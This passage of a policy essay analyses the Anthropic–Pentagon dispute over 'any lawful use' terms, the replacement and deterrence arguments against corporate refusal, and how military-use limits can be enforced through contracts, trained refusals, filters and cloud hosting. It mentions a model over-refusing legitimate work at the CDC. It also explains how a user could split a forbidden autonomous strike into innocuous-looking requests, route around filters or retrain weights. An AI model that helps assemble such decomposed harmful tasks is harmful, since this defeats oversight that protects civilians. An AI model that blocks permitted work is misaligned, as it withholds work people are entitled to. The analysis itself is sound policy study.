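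Even if a future model gave its developer dangerous power, agreeing to "any lawful use" would not reduce that power, because the company would still possess the model. In 1946 Congress responded to the atomic bomb with a law that kept nuclear weapons out of private hands, regardless of how cooperative a particular company was. If AI becomes a comparable danger, the democratic response would be a law that covers every developer.

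David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute also thinks governments will need a larger role. In Open Forum, he calls the Pentagon's position, that companies make AI and the government decides how to use it, defensible for now. But he says it "doesn't scale", because AI will affect too much of people's lives for governments to remain only customers and occasional regulators. Altman has suggested that the most advanced AI might have been better as a government project from the start. Neither argument justifies a defence secretary acting against one company without a clear mandate from Congress.

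### What voters have authorised

A use is lawful if no law forbids it, even if neither voters nor their representatives have approved it. Congress has never voted to let the Pentagon build profiles of everyone from purchased records. Even Thompson acknowledges that many safeguards people thought they had were "mostly due to the friction" of getting around them, and that AI removes that friction. He concludes that Congress should pass new laws and strengthen oversight, and that cheering for an unelected executive leads to a more despotic future.

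Ball agrees that the proper way to change policy is to pass a law, but thinks Congress has become so slow that people turn to contracts instead. He also warns against assuming that democratic control means control by the government. The executive is only one branch, and Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule came from a memorandum rather than a vote in Congress. An official who relies on that rule can say he answers to an elected president, but he can't say voters have considered the practice he wants to use Claude for.

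It doesn't follow that Anthropic speaks for voters either. When Congress has not addressed a practice, the company has no better claim than the Pentagon to know what Congress would decide. It can only refuse to help in the meantime. The government can still find other means, and lawmakers can overrule either side.

More than 30 former defence officials and technology policy leaders urged Congress to investigate the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic, according to Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach*. A letter reported in Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon's Tactics* asked Congress for clear policies on AI in domestic surveillance. The draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would give legal force to much of the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons.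 It would regulate these weapons, whereas Anthropic's contract term excluded them. If it passes, the Pentagon will be able to say that elected lawmakers considered the subject and chose a looser limit, and the democratic case against Anthropic's weapons restriction will be stronger than it was in February.

Polls are weaker evidence of what voters want, partly because the answers depend so much on the question. In a survey published in 2021, the polling company Ipsos asked about 19,000 adults in 28 countries how they felt about the use in war of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. It found that 61% were opposed and 21% were in favour. But a 2016 study by Michael Horowitz, who later worked on the Pentagon's directive, found that Americans became much more willing to use such weapons when told that this would protect US troops. Both surveys predate the dispute.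 They also measured attitudes to the weapons themselves, and someone who opposes autonomous weapons could still want Congress, rather than a supplier, to forbid them.

### Refusing on conscience

If Congress expressly authorised a use that Anthropic opposed, the company could no longer say that the law had failed to keep up, but its staff might still think the work was wrong. Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), a group of 14 scholars who supported Anthropic in court, argue that a use of technology can be legal and still be inappropriate. In Catholic teaching on just war, a person must judge whether an attack is proportionate to its military goal and whether it spares non-combatants. The scholars argue that this judgment requires practical wisdom, which pattern matching cannot replace, so no autonomous weapon could ever meet the standard. They acknowledge that their position is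 stricter than Anthropic's.

The scholars' case against mass surveillance depends partly on subsidiarity, the principle that the smallest competent body close to the people affected should make a decision. Mass surveillance gives the power to judge people to a distant authority that knows nothing about their daily lives. They think military surveillance of a whole population clearly violates the right to privacy, though they don't consider that right absolute.

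Companies have refused on moral grounds before to let governments use their products for lawful purposes. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer restricted sales of several of its medicines to stop American states from using them in lethal injections, which elected legislatures had approved. The states kept the death penalty, and some adopted other methods. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in 2024. Pfizer controlled only its own part in executions and left the decision about capital punishment to the states. But once many manufacturers had imposed similar restrictions, some states struggled to carry out executions at all, so refusals by many companies can together come close to vetoing a government policy.

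A company's conscience is also harder to identify than an individual engineer's, because a chief executive who refuses to build a weapon commits thousands of employees and shareholders who may disagree. His successor may disagree too. A commentary in Fortune (2026) praises Anthropic's refusal but calls the public's dependence on it "upside down" in a democracy, because the company could change its mind at any time. EFF likewise objects to leaving privacy to the "whims of private companies". Both objections show that the public needs a law, but they do not show that Anthropic should have agreed to the Pentagon's terms when there was no such law.

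Other critics think Anthropic refused too little. The Abolitionist Law Center (2026) and three other rights groups filed a brief that supported neither side. A lawyer for one of the groups called the company's restrictions "meager", because they allow mass surveillance of non-citizens in the United States and AI-assisted bombing that kills large numbers of civilians. The groups argued that the military's use of Claude was already illegal, since it left people too little time to check whether each target was lawful. If they are right, limiting the Pentagon to "any lawful use" would rule out much of what it was doing with the model, but only if someone outside the Pentagon could enforce that limit.

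## Whether one company's refusal changes the outcome

A company can have the right to refuse military work and still achieve nothing by refusing. The replacement argument is that another company will do the work instead, perhaps with fewer scruples. The deterrence argument is that a rival state will build the weapons anyway, so a country whose companies abstain risks defeat.

It is hard to argue both that another supplier would fill the gap left by a company's refusal and that the same refusal would weaken deterrence. If an adequate replacement is available at once, the army loses nothing and the refusal can't lead to defeat. A critic can consistently hold that a company achieves nothing by refusing alone but that it would be dangerous for companies to refuse together. In that case, the deterrence objection applies mainly to refusals that limit what the army can get.

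### A simple model

Suppose a customer wants to use a model for T months and the company refuses. A substitute appears with probability p, after a delay of d months, and provides a fraction q of the capability that the company's own model would have provided. On average, the refusal withholds this share of the capability:

1 − p × q × (1 − d/T)

The numbers below are invented and cover 24 months.

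| Invented example | Many equal suppliers | Single leader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a substitute (p) | 99% | 80% |
| Delay (d) | 1 month | 9 months |
| Quality of the substitute (q) | 100% | 70% |
| Share of capability withheld | 5% | 65% |

A refusal can also change what other companies consider acceptable, in either direction. If the leader's example made its rivals hesitate and the chance of a substitute fell to 60%, the share withheld would rise to 74%. If the customer punished the leader and frightened the rivals into signing, a substitute might be certain to arrive in three months, and the share withheld would fall to 39%.

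If the substitute is more dangerous, the comparison should count harm rather than capability. A weaker model may misidentify more targets, and a less careful supplier may leave out safeguards. If the substitute does h times as much harm per month as the refused model would have done, refusing reduces total harm only if p × h × (1 − d/T) is less than 1. Refusing would increase total harm if the substitute were almost twice as harmful in the single-leader example, or about 6% more harmful in a market with many equal suppliers. The concern about less scrupulous competitors is therefore most serious in a crowded market, where refusing also achieves least.

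This model includes only consequences. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that works on them offers him a job, and if he declines, it will hire someone who would do the research more zealously. Williams thought that a utilitarian would tell George to take the job, and that this advice leaves out the special responsibility people have for their own actions. A company could also refuse because it doesn't want to take part, whatever its competitors do. But if the company that replaces it really is worse, the refusal harms other people.

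The replacement argument also has an odd result when every company accepts it. Five companies could each supply a surveillance system, and each could truthfully say that its own decision made no difference, because the other four would have supplied one anyway.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to analyse drone video with AI, and Google supplied some of the technology. When Google's part became public in 2018, roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, as The Next Web recounts, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract. A few days later it published AI principles promising not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violate international norms. In October it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work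 would fit those principles.

Maven continued without Google. By the end of 2019, the data-analysis company Palantir had reportedly taken over Google's role, and Amazon, Microsoft and Anduril had reportedly worked on the project too. In February 2024 US forces used Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Palantir's Maven-related contracts could now be worth more than $1 billion, according to Air Force Times (2026).

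Google's withdrawal, which its staff forced, may have slowed Maven for a while, but it did not stop the project, and there seems to be no public estimate of the delay. It changed Google's own behaviour for longer, until the company removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and a colleague wrote in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI development amid global competition, which is close to the deterrence argument.

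Five months later Google signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. In late April 2026 it extended the agreement to classified networks, where the Pentagon may use Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm*.

Google still turned down one project. On 11 February 2026, it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, although its entry had advanced. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The Next Web adds that Google's official reason was a lack of resources. The withdrawal became public only in late April, so it is unlikely to have encouraged other companies to refuse before then.

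Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also entered that contest during its dispute with the Pentagon. The company's objection to autonomous weapons evidently did not extend to every project involving autonomous drones.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon already had contracts with the most obvious substitutes. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI all agreed to build prototypes for it, in deals worth up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the paperwork, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit.

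Claude was nevertheless the only one of their models on classified systems until xAI agreed to supply Grok for "all lawful use". Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported the deal on 23 February, three days before Amodei's public refusal. OpenAI followed within hours of Hegseth's move against Anthropic, and Google two months later. On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) lists them as OpenAI, Google, the cloud providers Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon Web Services, the chip maker Nvidia, the start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI by then.

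Officials had expected more difficulty. In mid-February one official conceded that "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). In March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start replacing Anthropic's products in operations in Iran (Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). One contractor told Reuters, in the report Air Force Times carried, that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months.

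Installing another model was easier than adapting the software and work that relied on Claude. Palantir had built some of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and needed to rebuild parts of its software. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. Others delayed the change because they expected the two sides to settle. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn worried that experienced users would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones.

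Emil Michael told reporters, however, that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude by 10 September. He said all of Maven had moved "months ago" and its users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A month later, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement was complete and had had no operational impact. He named the substitutes as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

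Both men had reasons to make the change sound easy, since Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and Sankar's company sells Maven. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. But the official mainly blamed missing features, such as the ability to build AI agents, so the difference is weak evidence about the quality of the new models. Even if one discounts the claims of success, the Pentagon replaced most of Claude's classified work in about half the time the contractor had predicted. It also kept using Claude in the meantime, so few users went without a model.

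Events therefore supported the replacement argument for ordinary military work. But Anthropic had offered to continue that work, and there is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used another company's model for either of the two purposes Anthropic ruled out. Kahn said in March that Claude was summarising information and had no connection to weapons. The Pentagon quickly found suppliers that would accept its clause, but this doesn't show that the uses Anthropic feared have happened, or that they would have happened if Anthropic had signed.

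### What the refusal did to the market

The dispute pushed some other suppliers toward limits and others away from them. OpenAI added limits on surveillance to its agreement after a backlash from the public and its own staff, according to Scientific American. Without Anthropic's example, fewer people might have known what limits to ask for. Customers also rewarded Anthropic's refusal. Fortune (2026) reported a surge in sign-ups for Claude.

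Before the Pentagon had punished anyone, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that a source in the talks had admitted that the Pentagon's public quarrel with Anthropic helped shape what Google, OpenAI and xAI could expect in their own negotiations. Google's later agreement suggests that the warning may have worked, although Google had other reasons to sign, including the business it stood to win.

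The longest-lasting effect may be on how the Pentagon buys AI. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it. After the break with Anthropic, he said of the available models, "I want all of them" (Fortune, 2026). *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) describes how generals began calling small defence companies such as Smack Technologies, which had 19 employees. The arms maker Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from losing Claude because it did not depend on one supplier, according to *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Michigan Public, 2026).

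In February the Pentagon's position was fairly close to the single-leader example, at least on classified systems. By October it was much closer to having many equal suppliers. A company that refuses therefore uses up some of its bargaining power, because the customer makes sure the next refusal will matter less. Open-weight models strengthen the customer further, since their makers can't take them back.

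### Refusing together

A joint refusal would avoid the replacement problem if it included every capable supplier. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four other companies could do the work and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all four refuse is 0.16%. If the first company's example raised each company's chance of refusing to 50%, the chance that all four refuse would still be only about 6%. An agreement among the companies could make a unanimous refusal much more likely, because nobody would lose business to a competitor by keeping it. But competitors who agree not to sell to a customer may break antitrust law, and an industry-wide boycott would be much closer than one company's refusal to the private veto that Anthropic's critics complain about.

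Employees can sometimes do what their companies can't, because they move between laboratories and sign each other's letters. The Maven petition is the clearest success. In 2026 Google's staff sent chief executive Pichai a letter opposing the classified deal, but the company signed it anyway. A director resigned in June and accused management of losing its "moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). By October two DeepMind researchers had left, and others had reportedly left or were preparing to, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

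In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, the researcher Alex Turner describes trying to stop the deal from inside. Senior managers insisted that Google would not give in. Turner wrote a framework of limits and oversight for government contracts, which no one evaluated, and asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, for help. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Google still accepted the Pentagon's terms.

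When Google faced protests over Maven in 2018, the contract was small and the government had not threatened to ruin a company that declined. By April 2026, Google's main rivals had signed and Anthropic was in court. The 2018 protests were also better timed, because thousands of employees objected while management was still deciding whether to renew. The resignations of June and later came after the deal. A company can usually replace one researcher, just as the Pentagon can replace one supplier, and a person who leaves can no longer argue inside. OpenAI's change of terms suggests that pressure can improve a contract even when it can't prevent one.

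### Whether abstaining invites defeat

Rival states are working on autonomous weapons. Russia's reportedly autonomous V2U drone runs on a small Chinese computer with an Nvidia processor, according to Ukrainian intelligence. If so, no refusal by a company that makes large language models would have prevented the drone's development. China said in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The Chinese state arms maker Norinco has shown a self-driving military vehicle that uses a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, and China's military parade in September 2025 included uncrewed combat aircraft and four-legged robots. But a parade reveals little about which weapons an army has put into service or how much autonomy it gives them.

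The deterrence argument also holds only if abstaining would leave a country at a serious disadvantage. AI's largest proven benefit to the US military so far may be in planning. Sankar, who sells the software, says that 50 people once needed two weeks to plan a day of 1,000 strikes, and that one person can now do it in four hours. With 40-hour weeks, that would reduce 4,000 hours of work to four. But Anthropic was willing to supply this kind of help. A limit on watching Americans would do little to weaken the US in a war with China. The argument is strongest against the ban on autonomous weapons, especially where jamming cuts the operator off from the weapon.

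The history of biological weapons supports part of the argument. President Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own after signing the treaty banning such weapons in 1972. American restraint did not lead to defeat, since the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Giving up autonomous drones might be harder if only other drones can stop thousands of drones attacking at once.

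### Rules for everyone

If a law banned a particular use, an American company could not profit by replacing a competitor that refused the work. The law would not bind foreign armies, which is why campaigners want a treaty. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already bans blinding lasers. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia among the three opposed.

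The convention's review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide what came next. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty. The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate one, because Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Members instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The instrument could eventually become a binding protocol, but its content and legal status are undecided, and any member can delay it again.

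Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both American and Russian opposition. The deterrence argument is therefore less convincing from US officials, who helped to block talks on rules that might have restrained their rivals. They could answer that Russia would cheat, as the Soviet Union did, and that inspectors would struggle to catch it. A software update can turn a drone that needs an operator's approval into one that doesn't.

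China's position is ambiguous. Since 2018 it has supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covers only weapons that, among other conditions, nobody can stop once they start, and few armies would want such a weapon. Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. That agreement is also vague, though it includes the two countries whose programmes matter most to each other.

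States that want stricter rules could negotiate outside the convention, as others did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. More than 160 states joined that treaty, though the United States, Russia and China never did. But states find it hard to keep a ban when war seems close and a rival they fear hasn't joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn from the treaty since 2025, citing the threat from Russia.

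## How limits on military use are enforced

A company that limits how an army may use its model needs a way to detect violations, just as states that ban a weapon do. This is harder on a classified network, where outsiders can't see who is using the model or for what. In April, months before it ruled on Anthropic's exclusion, the D.C. Circuit told the parties to explain whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them.

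A company can enforce a limit on military use by writing it into the contract, training the model to refuse, running filters, keeping the model on a cloud service instead of on the weapon, placing its own staff with the users, or ending the contract after a breach. Anthropic relied almost entirely on the contract for its two disputed limits. OpenAI says it has all six safeguards, and that this makes its limits easier to enforce than Anthropic's were.

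### The two arrangements

In her August ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic had a usage policy for the Pentagon but was "incapable of enforcing it technologically". The company delivers a finished model, which cannot change by itself, and then responds to the Pentagon's feedback. It does not run or supervise the tests that determine whether the Pentagon will use the model.

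OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) announces three limits: no use of its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. But the contract lets the Pentagon use the model for "all lawful purposes". Altman admitted that the 27 February deal was "definitely rushed", and on 2 March, after public criticism, the company added stricter wording on surveillance.

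| Means | Anthropic's government models | OpenAI's agreement, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Forbids lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | Allows all lawful purposes, with clauses on weapons and surveillance |
| Refusals | Trained into the model before delivery | Trained into the model, which OpenAI can improve over time |
| Filters | A monitor that cannot block anything, with scores Anthropic cannot see | OpenAI runs and updates them |
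| Hosting | Systems of the Pentagon and its contractors | Cloud only, never on a weapon |
| Company staff | Cannot see prompts | Cleared engineers and safety researchers |
| Ending the contract | Anthropic cannot shut down a delivered model | OpenAI may terminate after a breach |

The right-hand column is harder to check than the left. Lin had sworn evidence that the government did not rebut. The Intercept (2026) pointed out in March that OpenAI, by contrast, had released only snippets of its contract. OpenAI's account lists no amendment after 2 March, and there seems to be no public record of whether the classified-network agreements that the Pentagon announced on 1 May changed the terms. In September an OpenAI spokesman told Biddle that the signed agreement still reflected all three limits.

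### What a contract term can do

When a contract limits military use, the company learns of a breach only if somebody tells it. Biddle reports that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. The Pentagon can't cancel a term without the company's consent, but it can interpret the term narrowly or ignore it.

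A company's terms of use bind only those who agree to them. In 2023 OpenAI prohibited military use of its models, but several of its employees have since revealed that the Pentagon used them through Microsoft, which was licensed to offer them on its Azure cloud service under different policies (TechRadar).

The Pentagon ended its relationship with Anthropic over two terms that the company could not enforce technically, presumably because it expected its own lawyers and officers to feel obliged to follow them. A written limit gives an official a reason to refuse an order and a whistleblower a rule to cite, so the exact wording matters even when the supplier can't see how its model is used.

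OpenAI's contract bars the Pentagon from using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Because the Pentagon's directive allows autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, the clause may prohibit very little. Anthropic's restriction applied regardless of Pentagon policy.

OpenAI's original surveillance clause ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said such wording is not a complete prohibition and leaves the company's leaders with options (Glover, 2026, *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*). The March amendment is considerably stronger. Under it, the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the Pentagon accepts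 that this covers deliberate tracking with purchased data. Because agencies claim such purchases are legal, this is more than a promise to obey the law. The Pentagon also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, finds several gaps in the amendment. One is the word "intentionally", because the military could call its collection of Americans' data incidental. US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were Americans, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans. The government has also long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. The amendment's mention of the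 "use" of purchased data counts against that reading, but the contract excerpts don't define "tracking" or "monitoring". Laperruque also asks what would stop an excluded intelligence agency from having another military unit run a search for it.

### Whether the contract freezes today's law

OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to follow them even if the government relaxed them later. This began to matter in practice in June, when Trump ordered Hegseth to update the weapons directive. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

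Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the wording OpenAI has published does not fix the law at a certain date. When a contract allows "lawful" use without giving a date, courts ask whether the use is lawful when it happens. In 1871 a railway promised a couple named Mottley free travel for life, and in 1906 Congress banned free passes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that the promise was no longer enforceable. On Howard and Versweyveld's account, the Court held in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) that savings banks' agreement to comply with "all applicable statutes" included statutes Congress passed later. Parties that want to fix the law at a certain date use a "freezing clause", found mainly in international investment agreements. OpenAI has not published one, though Howard and Versweyveld allow that an unpublished one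 could exist.

The Mottley case is a poor match for OpenAI's concern because Congress had prohibited something the contract required, whereas OpenAI fears that the government will permit something its contract forbids. A customer can promise to use a product more narrowly than the law allows, and the Pentagon did so under Anthropic's terms for about two years. Such a promise would leave Congress free to pass any law. Howard and Versweyveld's argument that a government can't contract away its power to legislate is therefore weaker than their reading of the words.

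That reading is persuasive. OpenAI's best evidence for a freeze is a sentence that cites the weapons directive with its date, 25 January 2023. But that sentence is about testing, and Howard and Versweyveld read it as describing the directive, not promising to follow it. The clause on human control has no date. Mulligan's statement about what OpenAI intended would help in court only if the Pentagon had shared that intention. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, concludes that the contract holds the Pentagon to little beyond the law and its own policies, which it can change whenever it wants. Even if the contract did freeze the directive, the 2023 version already permits autonomous weapons.

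### Training a model to refuse

A model trained to refuse certain requests will still refuse them on an isolated network with no connection to its maker. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and to follow broader principles such as respect for privacy and political freedom. After delivery, the company cannot strengthen or remove this training, but someone who controls the weights could retrain the model to comply.

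Refusals depend on what the model can infer from a request. A model may turn down legitimate work, as Claude did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but it is also easy to get a model to help with work it should refuse. Someone who asks for the quickest route between 40 sets of coordinates could be delivering food or planning air strikes.

Anthropic can change what Claude refuses with each new version. At the May hearing, Judge Katsas said it made no difference whether the court considered the current model or the one the Pentagon would need in three months, because the later one would be "totally different" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). Each version of Claude must pass tests that use prompts imitating real work, and testers compare its answers with people's answers and with earlier results. These tests should reveal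 a general refusal to plan strikes but could miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances.

A customer may also ask for a model that refuses fewer requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a request for "minimal refusal rates" in a version of OpenAI's contract that the Pentagon released. OpenAI says this text was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. However, a separate document signed on 6 February shows that OpenAI had agreed to a version with the same number as the released text. A government lawyer confirmed that the released text was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after Biddle contacted OpenAI.

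What OpenAI signed remains unclear, but OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase. That is hard to reconcile with Mulligan's statement, quoted by Glover, that the department "was not asking us to modify how our models behave". She said the department's position was that OpenAI could build in any refusals it liked, as long as it didn't try to govern operations through a usage policy.

### Filters and the claim to verify

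A company can update a filter without retraining the model and can design it to look for patterns across many requests, but whoever runs the server can switch the filter off.

OpenAI says that running and updating its own filters will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits. The filters could catch an officer who openly asks the model to choose people to kill, but whether a use breaks a limit often depends on facts outside the text they examine. A filter can't detect whether a list of names came from a court-approved investigation or a data broker unless the user mentions it. It also can't detect how carefully an officer reads a list of targets before approving it. Laperruque cites Israel's Lavender system, whose human reviewers spent less than a minute on each AI-generated target. If OpenAI's users approved targets that quickly, the records would still look proper.

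The word "independently" also overstates OpenAI's position, because the company is checking its own product for a paying customer. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told Biddle that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She was discussing the risk forecasts that the Pentagon had ordered from all four AI suppliers, but the objection applies here too. OpenAI's filters may well give the company useful evidence, but the public can't see it because it concerns classified work.

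It is odd that the Pentagon accepted these filters, because Michael's original complaint was that Anthropic might change Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic had no means of doing that, but OpenAI says it can update the filters on a running service. If the filters can block a lawful order, the Pentagon has given OpenAI more practical power over operations than Anthropic had. If they can't, OpenAI's limits depend much more on the contract than the company suggests. Amodei took the second view in his leaked memo, calling OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though OpenAI had just won the work that Anthropic lost.

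The contract may describe how the limits are enforced. The 27 February version has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it before giving the document to The Intercept. The papers it released on Google and xAI have no such section. This is weak evidence that oversight is looser for those companies, because the government had not yet handed over their contracts for classified networks.

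### What cloud hosting rules out

OpenAI says that fully autonomous weapons would need its model on an "edge" device, meaning a computer on or near the weapon, and that its agreement allows only cloud hosting. This restriction does exclude some weapons, such as drones that must choose targets while their radio links are jammed. They cannot reach a model in a distant data centre, so they need to carry their own software.

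Many weapons keep their communications link, however, so a remote model could choose their targets. A drone flying at 30 metres a second would take about 17 minutes to reach an area 30 kilometres away. In that time, the model could spend ten seconds studying the latest images, pick a vehicle and send its coordinates to the drone, which would need only ordinary guidance to hit it. If no person had selected the vehicle, the system would be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, even though the model ran in the cloud. The D.C. Circuit similarly described Claude as a model that could identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch a strike, none of which requires the model to be on the weapon.

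According to Glover's summary, an unnamed source told The Verge that large models in the cloud already do much of the identifying and tracking of targets. The source added that mass surveillance needs so much data that an agency could hardly run it outside the cloud. OpenAI's claim that cloud hosting rules out autonomous weapons is therefore true only of weapons that have to work without a cloud connection, and cloud hosting does nothing to prevent surveillance.

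The main benefit of cloud deployment is that the company does not have to hand over a copy of the model that it can never change or recall. Even this benefit depends on who controls the servers. OpenAI says it runs the safeguards, but it does not name the operator of the classified cloud in its published account. If the Pentagon or one of its contractors can route requests around the filters, OpenAI might not notice.

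### Staff on site and the right to leave

People can notice things that filters miss. An engineer working beside an intelligence unit may hear what a search is for, or see that officers approve every target without checking it. OpenAI promises that engineers will help the government and that safety researchers will be "in the loop". The contract Biddle obtained says the engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run US operations.

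OpenAI's engineers working with the Pentagon are there to help the military use the model, not to audit it. The Pentagon decides which rooms and files they can access, and it can withdraw a clearance. An engineer who sees a breach can't describe classified details to the press, and perhaps not even to a superior at OpenAI who lacks the right clearance. Staff also get used to the work around them. They are most useful if they can report to someone outside the unit who has the authority to stop a use of the model, but OpenAI has not said publicly whether they can.

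Ending the contract is the last resort. OpenAI says it could do so if the government violated the terms, but doesn't expect that to happen. It would first have to discover the violation and then be willing to accuse its customer, knowing that the government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk merely for refusing new terms. The government would probably answer that the use was lawful. Cloud hosting makes the threat of termination more credible, because OpenAI could stop the service itself instead of asking the Pentagon to delete a file, though that power would alarm a commander in the middle of an operation.

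### One order under both arrangements

Suppose a colonel has a language model connected to a group of armed drones, and senior officials have approved the system under the Pentagon's directive. He types, "Find the rocket launchers in this valley, assign a drone to each one and strike without waiting for me."

If the military were using Claude on the terms Anthropic defended, the order would break the contract. A military lawyer who knew the terms could tell the colonel to stop. If nobody did, Claude might refuse because of its training, or it might treat the order as legitimate military work and obey. The monitor might record a high risk score, but it could not interrupt the strike, and Anthropic would not see the score or the order.

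The lawyer would have less to object to if the model were OpenAI's. The officials have approved a weapon that selects its own targets, so department policy arguably does not require human control, in which case the clause on autonomous weapons would not apply. The model could still refuse, a filter could block the order and alert OpenAI, or an engineer in the room could ask questions. The colonel would then complain that the company was obstructing a lawful use. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safeguards, but it is unclear from the published terms how that fits with the Pentagon's right to all lawful uses.

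A colonel who expected objections to the order could divide it into three requests. He could ask for a list of launchers with coordinates, then the nearest drone to each, and finally a short program that sends every new match to the drones' control software. Claude and OpenAI's model might well answer all three, since each resembles ordinary planning or programming. OpenAI might connect the requests if its filters compared them over time or its engineer saw the finished program. Anthropic would have no way to connect them, although its contract would still forbid the result.

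If the officials had not approved the system, OpenAI's contract would probably forbid the strike too. The colonel would then also be breaking the Pentagon's rules, and his superiors would have their own reasons to stop him.

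## Keeping a model from the public because it is dangerous

A company can't negotiate terms of use with each member of the public, as it can with an army, so it may decide not to sell the public a model it thinks is too dangerous for them to use. OpenAI withheld a model in 2019 that now looks harmless, and people who accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the danger in 2026 still cite that decision.

### GPT-2

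GPT-2 could continue almost any text fluently, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. In February 2019 the company published only the smallest of the four versions, without the training data or the training code. It released the other three in May, August and November, ending with the largest.

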